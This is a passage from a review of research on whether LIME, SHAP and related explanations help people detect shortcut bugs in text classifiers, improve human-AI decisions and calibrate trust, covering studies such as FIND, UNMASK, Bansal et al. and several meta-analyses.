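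LIME did best at the second task but failed at the first. The words it selected clearly indicated the predicted label, but they did so almost as well when the prediction was wrong (0.64 on both datasets) as when it was right (0.74 and 0.75). A person checking a wrong prediction would often see words that made the prediction look sensible.

The different kinds of fault probably explain much of the difference between the 2016 and 2019 results. An undertrained model may rely on sensible words but weight them badly, which a short list of top words does not reveal. Participants in 2019 also saw only one text per question, with about three words per model, whereas those in 2016 saw six texts with six words each. Some participants judged the highlighting itself. They tended to prefer the explanation with more highlighted text, and sometimes marked a model down for highlighting a phrase that crossed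 a sentence boundary.

### Disabling features instead of deleting words

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) has people judge what a network has learned overall instead of its individual predictions. Each CNN has 30 internal features, each responding to certain phrases. For each feature, FIND uses LRP to find the phrases in the training texts that activate it most, and displays them as a word cloud. Ten crowd workers say which label the word cloud suggests. If the majority answer differs from the label the feature supports in the model, FIND switches the feature off.

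The last layer of the network normally calculates the probability of each label as softmax(**Wf** + **b**), where **f** holds the 30 feature values, **W** their weights for each label and **b** a constant for each label. FIND replaces **W** with **W** ⊙ **Q**, which multiplies each weight by the matching entry in a table **Q** of ones and zeros. Setting a feature's column in **Q** to zero removes that feature's influence on every label. FIND then retrains only the last layer, using the original data.

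A first experiment tested whether people's judgements of the word clouds were informative. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features that people rated highest lowered the F-score from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten lowest-rated features raised it slightly, to 0.743. But on product categories, switching off the lowest-rated features lowered the score from 0.829 to 0.821, so some of them were useful.

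The researchers then trained CNNs on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and Atheism, with headers and footers removed. Based on crowd workers' answers, FIND disabled an average of 14.3 of the 30 features. The F-score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages collected by Ribeiro and colleagues. Many of the prominent words for Atheism had again been posters' names.

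FIND helped less when the training data had no obvious stray words. In clothing reviews, people rejected a feature that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews but not a reason for the label. After FIND disabled six features, the F-score on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701.

The results for gender bias were mixed. One set of CNNs classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and another classified posts as abusive or not. The researchers measured how far the error rates for texts mentioning men and for texts mentioning women each differed from the overall rate, then added the two differences. Lower totals are better.

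| Task and measure | Original | Crowd feedback | One annotator, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: false-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Surgeon or nurse: false-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Surgeon or nurse: F-score | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive posts: false-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| Abusive posts: false-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
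| Abusive posts: F-score | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

Crowd feedback reduced the bias in the first task but increased it in the second. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and workers reasonably said these phrases suggested abuse. The researchers then asked one annotator to reject every feature whose main phrases mentioned gender. This reduced the bias in both tasks, but the rule targeted a bias the researchers already knew about.

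FIND shows that people can repair a neural text classifier through explanations, but it is not evidence for LIME or SHAP. Its usefulness also depends on the network. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues got less promising results with LSTMs, where disabling features with middling ratings could harm the classifier more than disabling the ones people rated best. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so people would have to judge 768 sets of phrases instead of 30.

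### A bug nobody suspects

The strongest evidence on unknown bugs comes from images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images for one label. They tested whether a model had learned the cue by adding it to images the model had not assigned to that label. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to that label, and as sound only if fewer than 10% did.

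In the study with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights influential pixels, TCAV measures the effect of a concept named in advance, and influence functions rank the training images that mattered most. The table gives median ratings.

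| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know what to look for, though the ratings are a little more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but a company might still release a model with a middling rating.

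The researchers also found that four methods that use the network's gradients, including SmoothGrad, often raised false alarms by highlighting the hospital tag even in models that did not rely on it. The study did not test LIME, SHAP or any text. This result may not carry over to LIME and SHAP on text, because they should give a score close to zero to a word that never affects the output.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. This kind of measure can show that explanations contain a sign of the fault, but not whether a person who isn't expecting the fault would notice that sign.

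For text as for images, an explanation can show the cue only if the input contains it. A developer who suspects "Posting" can pick posts that contain the word and check its score for Atheism, much as Adebayo and colleagues advise for visible cues in images, but a developer with no suspicion doesn't know which posts to pick. Reading the explanations by eye can also mislead. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions for inputs unlike the training data sometimes look similar to those from a model trained on such inputs.

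### Planting decoy words

To test whether people can find unknown bugs in text models, researchers need models with bugs that the researchers know about but the participants don't. Idahl and colleagues propose a public collection of such models, each trained on data containing a "decoy", a planted cue that predicts the label.

For a model to learn a decoy, the decoy should be simpler or more reliable than the proper reasons for the label, and common enough to affect training. The model must also be able to represent it, so a decoy based on word positions would not work with a bag-of-words classifier. To check that the model has learned the decoy, researchers test it on the original data alongside a model trained on that data. If it does much worse than the other model, it has probably learned the decoy.

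The decoy should also look natural. In an earlier dataset, researchers inserted "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones at random places, producing phrases like "take text the movie to a higher level". People could spot this without explanations by reading a few reviews. Idahl and colleagues created their decoy by removing the negative reviews that contain "movie", which leaves every remaining sentence intact.

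Whether anyone finds this decoy depends largely on which texts they look at. Idahl and colleagues show explanations of four reviews from the altered dataset. The influence of "movie" is easy to notice, but only in the two that contain the word. So few reviews contain it that someone picking them at random would rarely see it. Earlier experiments often avoided this problem by showing participants only texts affected by the bug, which a developer could not do without already knowing about the bug.

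Idahl and colleagues want experiments to measure both whether people find a bug and how quickly they find it. They did not test their proposal on people. A study based on it could show one group only reviews and predictions, add LIME explanations for a second group and SHAP explanations for a third, and let everyone choose which reviews to read. It could then score each group by its repaired model's accuracy on reviews where "movie" no longer predicts the label.

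### Searching for shortcuts automatically

A developer in 2026 can also have software look for the bug. UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and has it propose surface patterns that should not matter for the task. The language model writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK runs these programs on the training data and keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then checks whether the classifier favours that label even on texts that contain the pattern but for which that label is wrong. Finally, it uses the rewriting test described earlier to check whether removing each remaining pattern changes the prediction.

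Patterns written as programs can express rules that word scores can't, such as the one about text length that LIME missed in the eli5 tutorial. On MNLI, the patterns included the length of the second sentence and the number of words the two sentences share.

UNMASK also uses the patterns to repair the model. It forms equal-sized groups of texts with and without each pattern for every label, then retrains the model on them. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several retraining methods. The best one raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set that exposes models which rely on shared words. It lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by at most 1.2 points. On toxic comments, a different method raised accuracy in the worst subset from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier method that needed people to label the groups had reached 70.1%.

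Listing the words most associated with each label was less effective for discovery than UNMASK. For toxic comments, the top ten words were all insults, which are good reasons to call a comment toxic. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight groups marked in the dataset, all but "male" and "female". Better discovery did not always lead to better repair. With one of the other retraining methods, accuracy in the worst subset was 69.3% using the list of insults and 66.0% using UNMASK's patterns.

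UNMASK can't find a bias in topic or tone unless a short program can detect it. It also often removes several patterns in one edit, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) uses word scores to find failures, but a program reads the scores instead of a person. The program picks the highest-scoring word in a text, and a language model softens or removes it, for example by changing "superb" to "good". Other models check that the new text still means the same and reads naturally. If the classifier's label changes anyway, the program records a failure. Chen and Besenk tested four small language models on film reviews, news and software issues. The failures suggested that the models relied too much on names and formatting.

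The paper reports that this approach finds 2.30 times as many verified failures as simple rules such as deleting a word. Most of that gain comes from the language model's rewriting, not from the explanations. When the program chose the word to soften by its score, 4.63% of the edits produced a verified failure, compared with 3.91% when it chose a word at random. For a second type of edit, which inserts a distracting word, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged across both types of edit, choosing words at random with the same rewriting would still have found about twice as many failures as the simple rules.

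The scores came from occlusion, which masks one word at a time. Chen and Besenk chose it because it worked better than Integrated Gradients and attention scores, but they did not test LIME or SHAP. Better scores might make the explanations more useful here, although even a perfect ranking can't help much if the classifier fails on many different words.

### What a person can still add

With both 2026 systems, someone still has to decide which cues are legitimate. In UNMASK, the language model first proposes patterns that should not matter, and the rewriting test corrects some of its mistakes. None of the 13 sentiment words it tested in two sets of film reviews counted as a shortcut, because BERT's prediction barely changed when another expression of the same opinion replaced the word. Harder cases depend on what the developer wants the model to do. For example, a name is a useful cue for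 sorting messages by sender but a bad one for sorting them by subject.

Both papers used people to check the edited texts. For UNMASK, people audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. For Chen and Besenk, crowd workers checked 383 edits and judged that 74% of the softened texts both kept the label and read naturally, compared with 19% when the program had only deleted a word. These checks show that the tests are mostly sound, but not whether a person reading word scores would find bugs that the software misses or find the same bugs faster.

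Word scores are most likely to help when a developer already has a suspicious prediction, such as a harmless comment that the classifier has flagged as toxic. Within seconds, LIME or SHAP can give the developer a few words in that comment to check. The developer can test those words and then search the training data for other comments containing any word that changes the label. UNMASK starts from patterns that recur across thousands of texts, so it may miss the pattern responsible for that prediction.

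## Whether explanations improve people's own decisions

When a classifier flags a harmless comment as toxic, a developer wants to fix the classifier, while a moderator only has to decide whether to remove the comment, using the prediction as advice. An explanation is useful to the moderator if it makes these decisions more accurate or quicker. It might help by showing when the prediction is wrong. For example, a moderator who sees that a comment about killing time was flagged because of the word "kill" can overrule the classifier.

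### A fair comparison

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, use the term complementary performance for cases where a person and a model together do better than either alone:

accuracy(person with model) > max[ accuracy(person alone), accuracy(model alone) ]

If a person using the model decides less accurately than the model alone, letting the model decide would produce more correct decisions, although law or ethics may still require a human to make them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) uses "synergy" to mean that a person and a model together do better than either alone. It reports that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically, but that little is known about when it arises if people see the model's output before they decide.

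To test whether explanations help, a study needs a control group that sees the same predictions without explanations, because the predictions alone may produce complementary performance. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) used this design with tabular data. One group worked unaided, a second saw a model's predictions, and a third also saw explanations in the form of if-then rules. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) report the groups' accuracy in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. On census records, the three groups scored 64%, 70% and 73%, so the predictions alone account for six of the nine points gained by people with explanations. When the task was to predict reoffending, the scores were 63.7%, 63.9% and 60.0%, in the same order.

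Even this control is not enough if the model is much more accurate than the people, because anything that gets them to follow the model more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it gives them any information about the case.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task that Arora and colleagues later used for simulation. The model was a linear classifier with 87% accuracy. Each group had 80 people, who each labelled 20 reviews. Some saw the ten words with the largest weights in the model, shown in blue, with darker shades for larger weights. The weights came directly from the model, so the experiment did not need LIME or SHAP. The colours did not show which label a word supported.

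| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words without showing the predicted label improved people's accuracy only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain came from the three training examples. One was a fake review with many highlighted uses of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern in other reviews.

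With the label, the highlights added 10.6 points. This looks like good evidence that they helped people judge the reviews, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. People who saw the label and the highlights followed the model 78.7% of the time. Someone who followed it that often at random, without any idea of when it was right, would score

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

or 71.2%, against the 72.5% that people achieved. Nearly all of their accuracy therefore reflects how often they followed the model, not how well they chose when to follow it.

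Lai and Tan also tried highlighting random words. People then followed the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more than with the label alone. By the same calculation, that rate would give an accuracy of about 67%, five points above the label-only group, even though random highlights contain no information. People followed the model more often with the real highlights than with the random ones, so they did respond to the content. But a person who ignored the highlights and always accepted the model's label would have scored 87%.

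Bansal and colleagues looked at earlier studies of income prediction, surgical risk, nutrition and house prices, and found that explanations brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but the model alone was still more accurate. In the income study, people were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the model, which was right 75% of the time by itself.

### Reviews that people judge as well as the model

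Bansal and colleagues, including LIME co-inventor Marco Tulio Ribeiro, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, to give explanations a better chance of helping. Crowd workers decided whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative, with a RoBERTa classifier's predictions to help them. The researchers picked 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the classifier got 84% of each set right. They paid a bonus for scores above 90%, so workers could not earn it by accepting every prediction.

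Every group with a model saw its prediction and confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match its real error rate more closely. Some groups also saw words that LIME had selected. One display highlighted only the evidence for the predicted label, and another highlighted evidence for both labels in different colours. A third, called adaptive, showed evidence for both labels only when the model's confidence was below its median. For another group, one of the researchers, rather than LIME, chose the highlighted phrases.

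A third task used 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), on which the model scored 65%. Highlighting words would not explain an argument, so the researchers supplied short written explanations based on a preparation book.

Each group had about 100 people. The table gives average accuracies as listed by Schemmer and colleagues, which are approximate.

| Group | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
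|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82.0% | 87.5% | 58.0% |
| Model alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Prediction and confidence | 89.0% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Plus evidence for the predicted answer | 88.0% | 92.0% | 68.5% |
| Plus evidence for the top two answers | 87.5% | 91.0% | 68.0% |
| Plus adaptive explanation | 88.0% | 92.0% | 70.0% |
| Plus adaptive explanation by a person | 89.5% | 91.0% | – |

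Every group that worked with a model was more accurate than either people or the model alone, but no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the model's prediction and confidence. The LSAT explanations all came from people. For beer reviews, the published figures imply that highlighting LIME's evidence for the predicted label changed accuracy by about −0.9 points (95% interval −2.4 to +0.6). This is unusually strong evidence against a large benefit from LIME on text, at least for a task this easy.

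The averages hide two effects that nearly cancel. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, evidence for the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If *p* is the model's accuracy, an explanation changes a person's overall accuracy by

*p* × (change when the model is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change when the model is wrong)

When the model is right 84% of the time, a two-point gain in people's accuracy on its correct predictions offsets a loss of more than ten points on its mistakes. A company that looked only at average accuracy could therefore introduce explanations that make its staff much worse at catching the model's errors.

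Book reviews were an exception, where the same kind of explanation raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people working alone, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing a few of these mistakes.

Explanations may have had little to add because the model's confidence already indicated where most of its mistakes were. The model made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 predictions with lower confidence. A person could find most of the mistakes by reading those 25 reviews carefully. The adaptive display encouraged this, since people accepted fewer of the model's uncertain predictions when they saw evidence for both sides. But they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and the display gave them no extra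 help with the one mistake that the model made confidently.

### Toxic comments and hate speech

Moderation is a harder test because the evidence in a comment is often less clear than in a review. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. They scored 54.4% alone, 52.5% with a model's prediction, and between 51.8% and 52.6% with one of three types of highlighting. The highlights led people to miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, possibly because they concentrated on the coloured words and paid less attention to the rest.

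Professional moderators know their platform's rules well, so they have less room to become more accurate. They do have to work through a great many posts. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested whether explanations made 25 moderators at Snapchat faster. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings:

- only the post, with a note that someone had reported it as potentially harmful;
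- the post and the text of the rule it supposedly broke;
- the post with coloured tags on the relevant words and a key to their meaning.

In one of the paper's examples, "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected group, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the settings and the set of posts used in each varied between moderators.

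Showing moderators the text of the rule made no difference to their speed. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of about 18 seconds, and accuracy did not change significantly. At that rate, a moderator would save about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. The second setting serves as a control because moderators also saw what was supposedly wrong with the post, but not which words were the problem. This suggests that the tags saved the time, rather than the information about what was wrong.

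Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with the tags and three became slower. All three had seen the tags in their first setting, when they were still getting used to posts unlike those they normally review. Accuracy is harder to interpret than speed. About 90% of the posts broke the rules, so a moderator who marked every post as a violation would have scored about 90%, close to the best moderator's 92%. Accuracy was also measured against crowd workers' answers, and crowd workers may know the rules less well than the moderators.

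The benefit to users is real, but the tags came from human annotators, not from LIME or SHAP, and the researchers corrected and improved them by hand. About 10% of the posts had deliberately wrong explanations, to imitate a model's errors. The best available model for producing such tags had an F-score of only 0.53, so a moderator using it would see wrong tags far more often than that.

### SHAP on tabular alerts

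The closest experiment on SHAP used tabular data. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, studied alerts, which are cases that a model has flagged and a person must confirm or reject, such as suspected fraud at a bank. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly predicted that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw five facts and the model's confidence. After judging ten cases, the students saw the same cases again with SHAP scores and could change their answers.

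Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that was not significant (p = .346). Because a sample can be too small to detect a real difference, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a change of five percentage points or more in either direction. The test treated nearly 1,000 answers from about 100 students as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

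In a second experiment, 57 people judged whether a model was right about pupils' results in mathematics. Each case gave 13 facts about a pupil, and participants saw it only once, with or without SHAP. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, though this smaller experiment could not rule out a modest effect.

SHAP did change how people reasoned. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 with SHAP. One way an explanation should help is by pointing out facts people would have overlooked, but here that did not lead to noticeably better decisions. Students in the first experiment also wrote that they relied heavily on the model's confidence. If a SHAP score looked odd, they typically adjusted that confidence up or down in their heads.

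The fraud analysts described earlier also worked with tabular data, and they were most accurate when they had no model at all.

### What the meta-analyses found

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have compared showing people predictions with explanations to showing them predictions alone. Because the experiments use different tasks, a meta-analysis usually converts each effect into standard deviations, the typical spread of scores between people.

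| | Schemmer and colleagues (2022) | Haag (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| Explained prediction against no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The large effects in the second row come mostly from the predictions. In Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, the explanations themselves have a statistically significant but tiny effect of 0.09 standard deviations. If people's scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is about one more correct decision in 110.

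The real effect may be smaller still. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, such as from unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer significant. Attributions such as those from LIME and SHAP had an effect of 0.11, which did not differ significantly from that of similar examples (0.07) or of counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the prediction (−0.02).

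Neither meta-analysis gives a separate estimate for LIME or SHAP on text. Four of the nine articles in Schemmer and colleagues use text, but only the toxicity experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick is included in the comparison between explanations and predictions alone. Schemmer and colleagues treat a confidence score as a kind of explanation. Every group with a model in the LIME experiment on beer and book reviews saw a confidence score, so that experiment is included only in the comparison with unaided people. Their only SHAP result comes from a tabular experiment with nine people per group. In Haag's larger collection, at least five articles use text and at least two test SHAP or LIME, but those two use tabular data.

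Schemmer and colleagues report that explained predictions help people more with text (0.72) than with tables (0.01). This compares people who saw explained predictions with people who had no help, so the difference could simply mean that the models gave better advice about text. It isn't evidence that explanations work better for text.

The text experiments in Haag's collection had conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that people judged whether tweets were hate speech against Asian people more accurately with highlighted words than with the prediction alone. Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) found no such improvement for offensive tweets. An average near zero can therefore include some displays that help and others that harm, and Haag warns against assuming that the same design will work for every task.

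Complementary performance appears to be uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks. According to MIT Sloan, their analysis covers 106 experiments, and combinations did better where people outperformed the AI on their own. Bansal and colleagues got complementary performance in every group partly because they had chosen reviews on which neither people nor the AI performed much better than the other.

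### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can improve a person's decision if it makes checking the model's answer less work than solving the problem from scratch. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites the stronger claim that explanations are useful only when people can use them to verify a prediction step by step.

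One school mathematics problem in the study asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. A solution might calculate a width of 60 inches, convert it to 5 feet, find a length of 10 feet the same way, and multiply the two to get 50. A reader can check each step with arithmetic, without knowing anything about the model. If a solution omits the conversion from inches to feet, the reader can see the mistake in the written steps.

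Zhou and colleagues gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each, nine of which contained a planted mistake. Students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, find the wrong step. One group read ordinary text. The other three groups used interactive displays that showed the steps as text, as simple program code or as a diagram. All three displays had coloured quantities, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution.

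| Display | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The third column is the best evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% correctly, better than any group, but could not have found the wrong steps that way. Students did significantly better with each of the three interactive displays than with ordinary text, both at judging solutions and at finding the wrong steps. No two displays differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying error, so its claim of an overall difference in time deserves little weight.

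Every group saw a full solution, so the experiment shows that a better layout helps people check an explanation. It didn't test whether people do better with an explanation than with the answer alone. Real solutions from a good model would also contain far fewer mistakes than the ones in the experiment, and people who find nothing wrong in 50 solutions may check less carefully.

Word scores rarely let a person check a model's prediction without reading the whole text. Suppose LIME highlights "smooth" and "refreshing" in a beer review that the model calls positive. The reader can confirm that these are words of praise, but the review may end by saying that the beer is not worth the money. Finding out requires reading the whole review, after which the reader no longer needs the explanation. In their pilot study, Bansal and colleagues noticed that highlighting the first sentence could lead people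 to stop reading before a negative ending. Participants in the main study needed only about 17 seconds per review, so an explanation could save them little time anyway.

When people judge whether a hotel review is fake, the highlighted words may be the ones the model uses, but a reader who sees "my" highlighted still can't tell whether the writer stayed at the hotel. Checking this would take a fact about the guest, such as a booking record, which no attribution can supply.

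A prediction made for a bad reason can still be correct. If the newsgroup classifier labels a post Atheism because of the word "Posting", the post may still be about atheism. People have to read the post itself to decide.

Persuasive explanations can fail for the same reason. For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote an argument for each answer they needed to explain, right or wrong, in the same tone and at the same length. Participants could tell a good argument from a bad one only by doing the reasoning the question tested.

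The tags on hate speech are more like a mathematical solution because a few words can be enough to decide the case. If a post contains "immigrants are parasites", a moderator who knows the rules can confirm the violation from those three words. But no highlighted phrase can prove that a post is harmless, because the violation might be elsewhere in it.

LIME or SHAP might sometimes do the same job as the tags on Snapchat's posts. Partition SHAP can give one score to a phrase like "are parasites", and an experienced moderator could recall which rule the phrase breaks. But Partition SHAP would also give a high score to any other words that made the model more confident, including the name of a group that people often insult. The moderator would then have to work out whether the highlighted words were the offence or only its target, which the tags showed directly.

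## Separating explanation quality from user trust

When people trust a classifier more after seeing LIME or SHAP scores, they may have learned that the model works well, or the scores may have reassured them about a model that doesn't. A trust questionnaire can't distinguish these two cases, and someone looking for bugs needs to know which one it is.

### Attitudes and behaviour

Trust is a user's attitude towards a model, and reliance is what the user does with its advice. A moderator with thousands of comments to check may accept a classifier's labels without trusting them. Reliance is appropriate when the moderator follows the correct labels and overrules the wrong ones. Perceived usefulness is the user's rating of how much an explanation helped. It can also be misleading. For example, the students who studied AI-text detectors rated LIME highly but then predicted the detectors' outputs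 less accurately.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a trust questionnaire and how often they followed a model's recommendations. The answers therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. Reported trust tended to be lower among people who checked the evidence behind the recommendations and slightly higher among those who used the model's explanations.

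*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) lists complaints about trust questionnaires, including that they are unreliable and that people misread the items. It instead measures reliance, which it calls "demonstrated trust". This avoids the problems with questionnaires, but more reliance is an improvement only when the advice is right.

Researchers have started to measure appropriate reliance directly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments that did so, 20 of which also collected ratings such as trust or confidence. They argue that these ratings can't replace measurements of behaviour, since people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them.

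### When an explanation should lower trust

The newsgroup classifier's 94% test accuracy gives people a reason to trust it, but an accurate explanation, with "Posting" and "Host" at the top, gives them a reason to stop. If a less accurate explanation listed "God" and "atheists" instead, people would keep trusting the classifier, so an experiment that ranked explanations by trust would rank the less accurate one higher.

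Suppose people who see only predictions rate their trust in a sound model and a faulty one at 3.5 out of 5 each. Explanation X raises both ratings to 4.2. Explanation Y raises the sound model's rating to 4.0 and lowers the faulty model's to 2.0. Average trust goes up by 0.7 with X and down by 0.5 with Y, but only Y helps people choose between the models. An experiment has to include both kinds of model to detect this difference.

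Many experiments don't separate explanation quality from user trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), average trust was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. That may interest a company that wants its programmers to adopt the tool, but the ratings don't show whether the tool's comments on the code were right, or whether the programmers could tell when the comments were wrong.

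Some evidence suggests that people can show worse judgement when they have more trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which, when the model was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

### The correlation of 0.20

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper.

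The results varied a lot between studies, and chance would not explain about 78% of that variation. Based on the published figures, the true correlation would lie between about 0 and 0.37 in most settings, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

The average also doesn't measure whether the trust was deserved. If half the studies had used faulty models and the explanations had exposed the faults, trust would have risen in one half and fallen in the other, and the overall correlation would have been close to zero. The correlation can therefore be low when explanations are excellent and high when they are persuasive but useless. Atf and Lewis quote a related point from Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who write that interpretable models "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

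The meta-analysis doesn't support conclusions about LIME or SHAP specifically, because it gives no separate result for the 30 studies that used methods of that type. Sixty of all the studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. The paper shows signs of careless reporting, such as giving a test statistic of 17.1 in a table and 7.68 in the text for the same analysis. The correlation is nearly the same in both places, so the main result probably holds.

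### Two reliance ratios

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers usually have people answer alone, see the model's advice and then answer again. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for this design, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out case by case:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times a person switched to the right answer / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

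relative self-reliance (RSR) = times a person kept the right answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose a moderator labels 100 comments as toxic or harmless. On 20 of them, the moderator is wrong at first and the classifier is right, and the moderator switches to the classifier's label on 12. RAIR is 12/20 = 0.6. On another 10, the moderator is right at first and the classifier is wrong, and the moderator keeps the original label on 7. RSR is 7/10 = 0.7.

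The ratios leave out the other 70 comments, where the moderator and the classifier agreed from the start, because nobody can tell what the advice contributed there. Raees and Papangelis report that about half of the experiments they reviewed used an older approach that measures only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Under that approach, a moderator who would have got a comment right anyway gets credit for relying on the classifier appropriately.

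Neither ratio means much without the other. A person who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. A person who switches at random in 60% of disagreements has a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4. Random switching gives ratios that add up to 1, so a higher total, such as the moderator's 1.3, suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad.

Explanations often raise either relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR) and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

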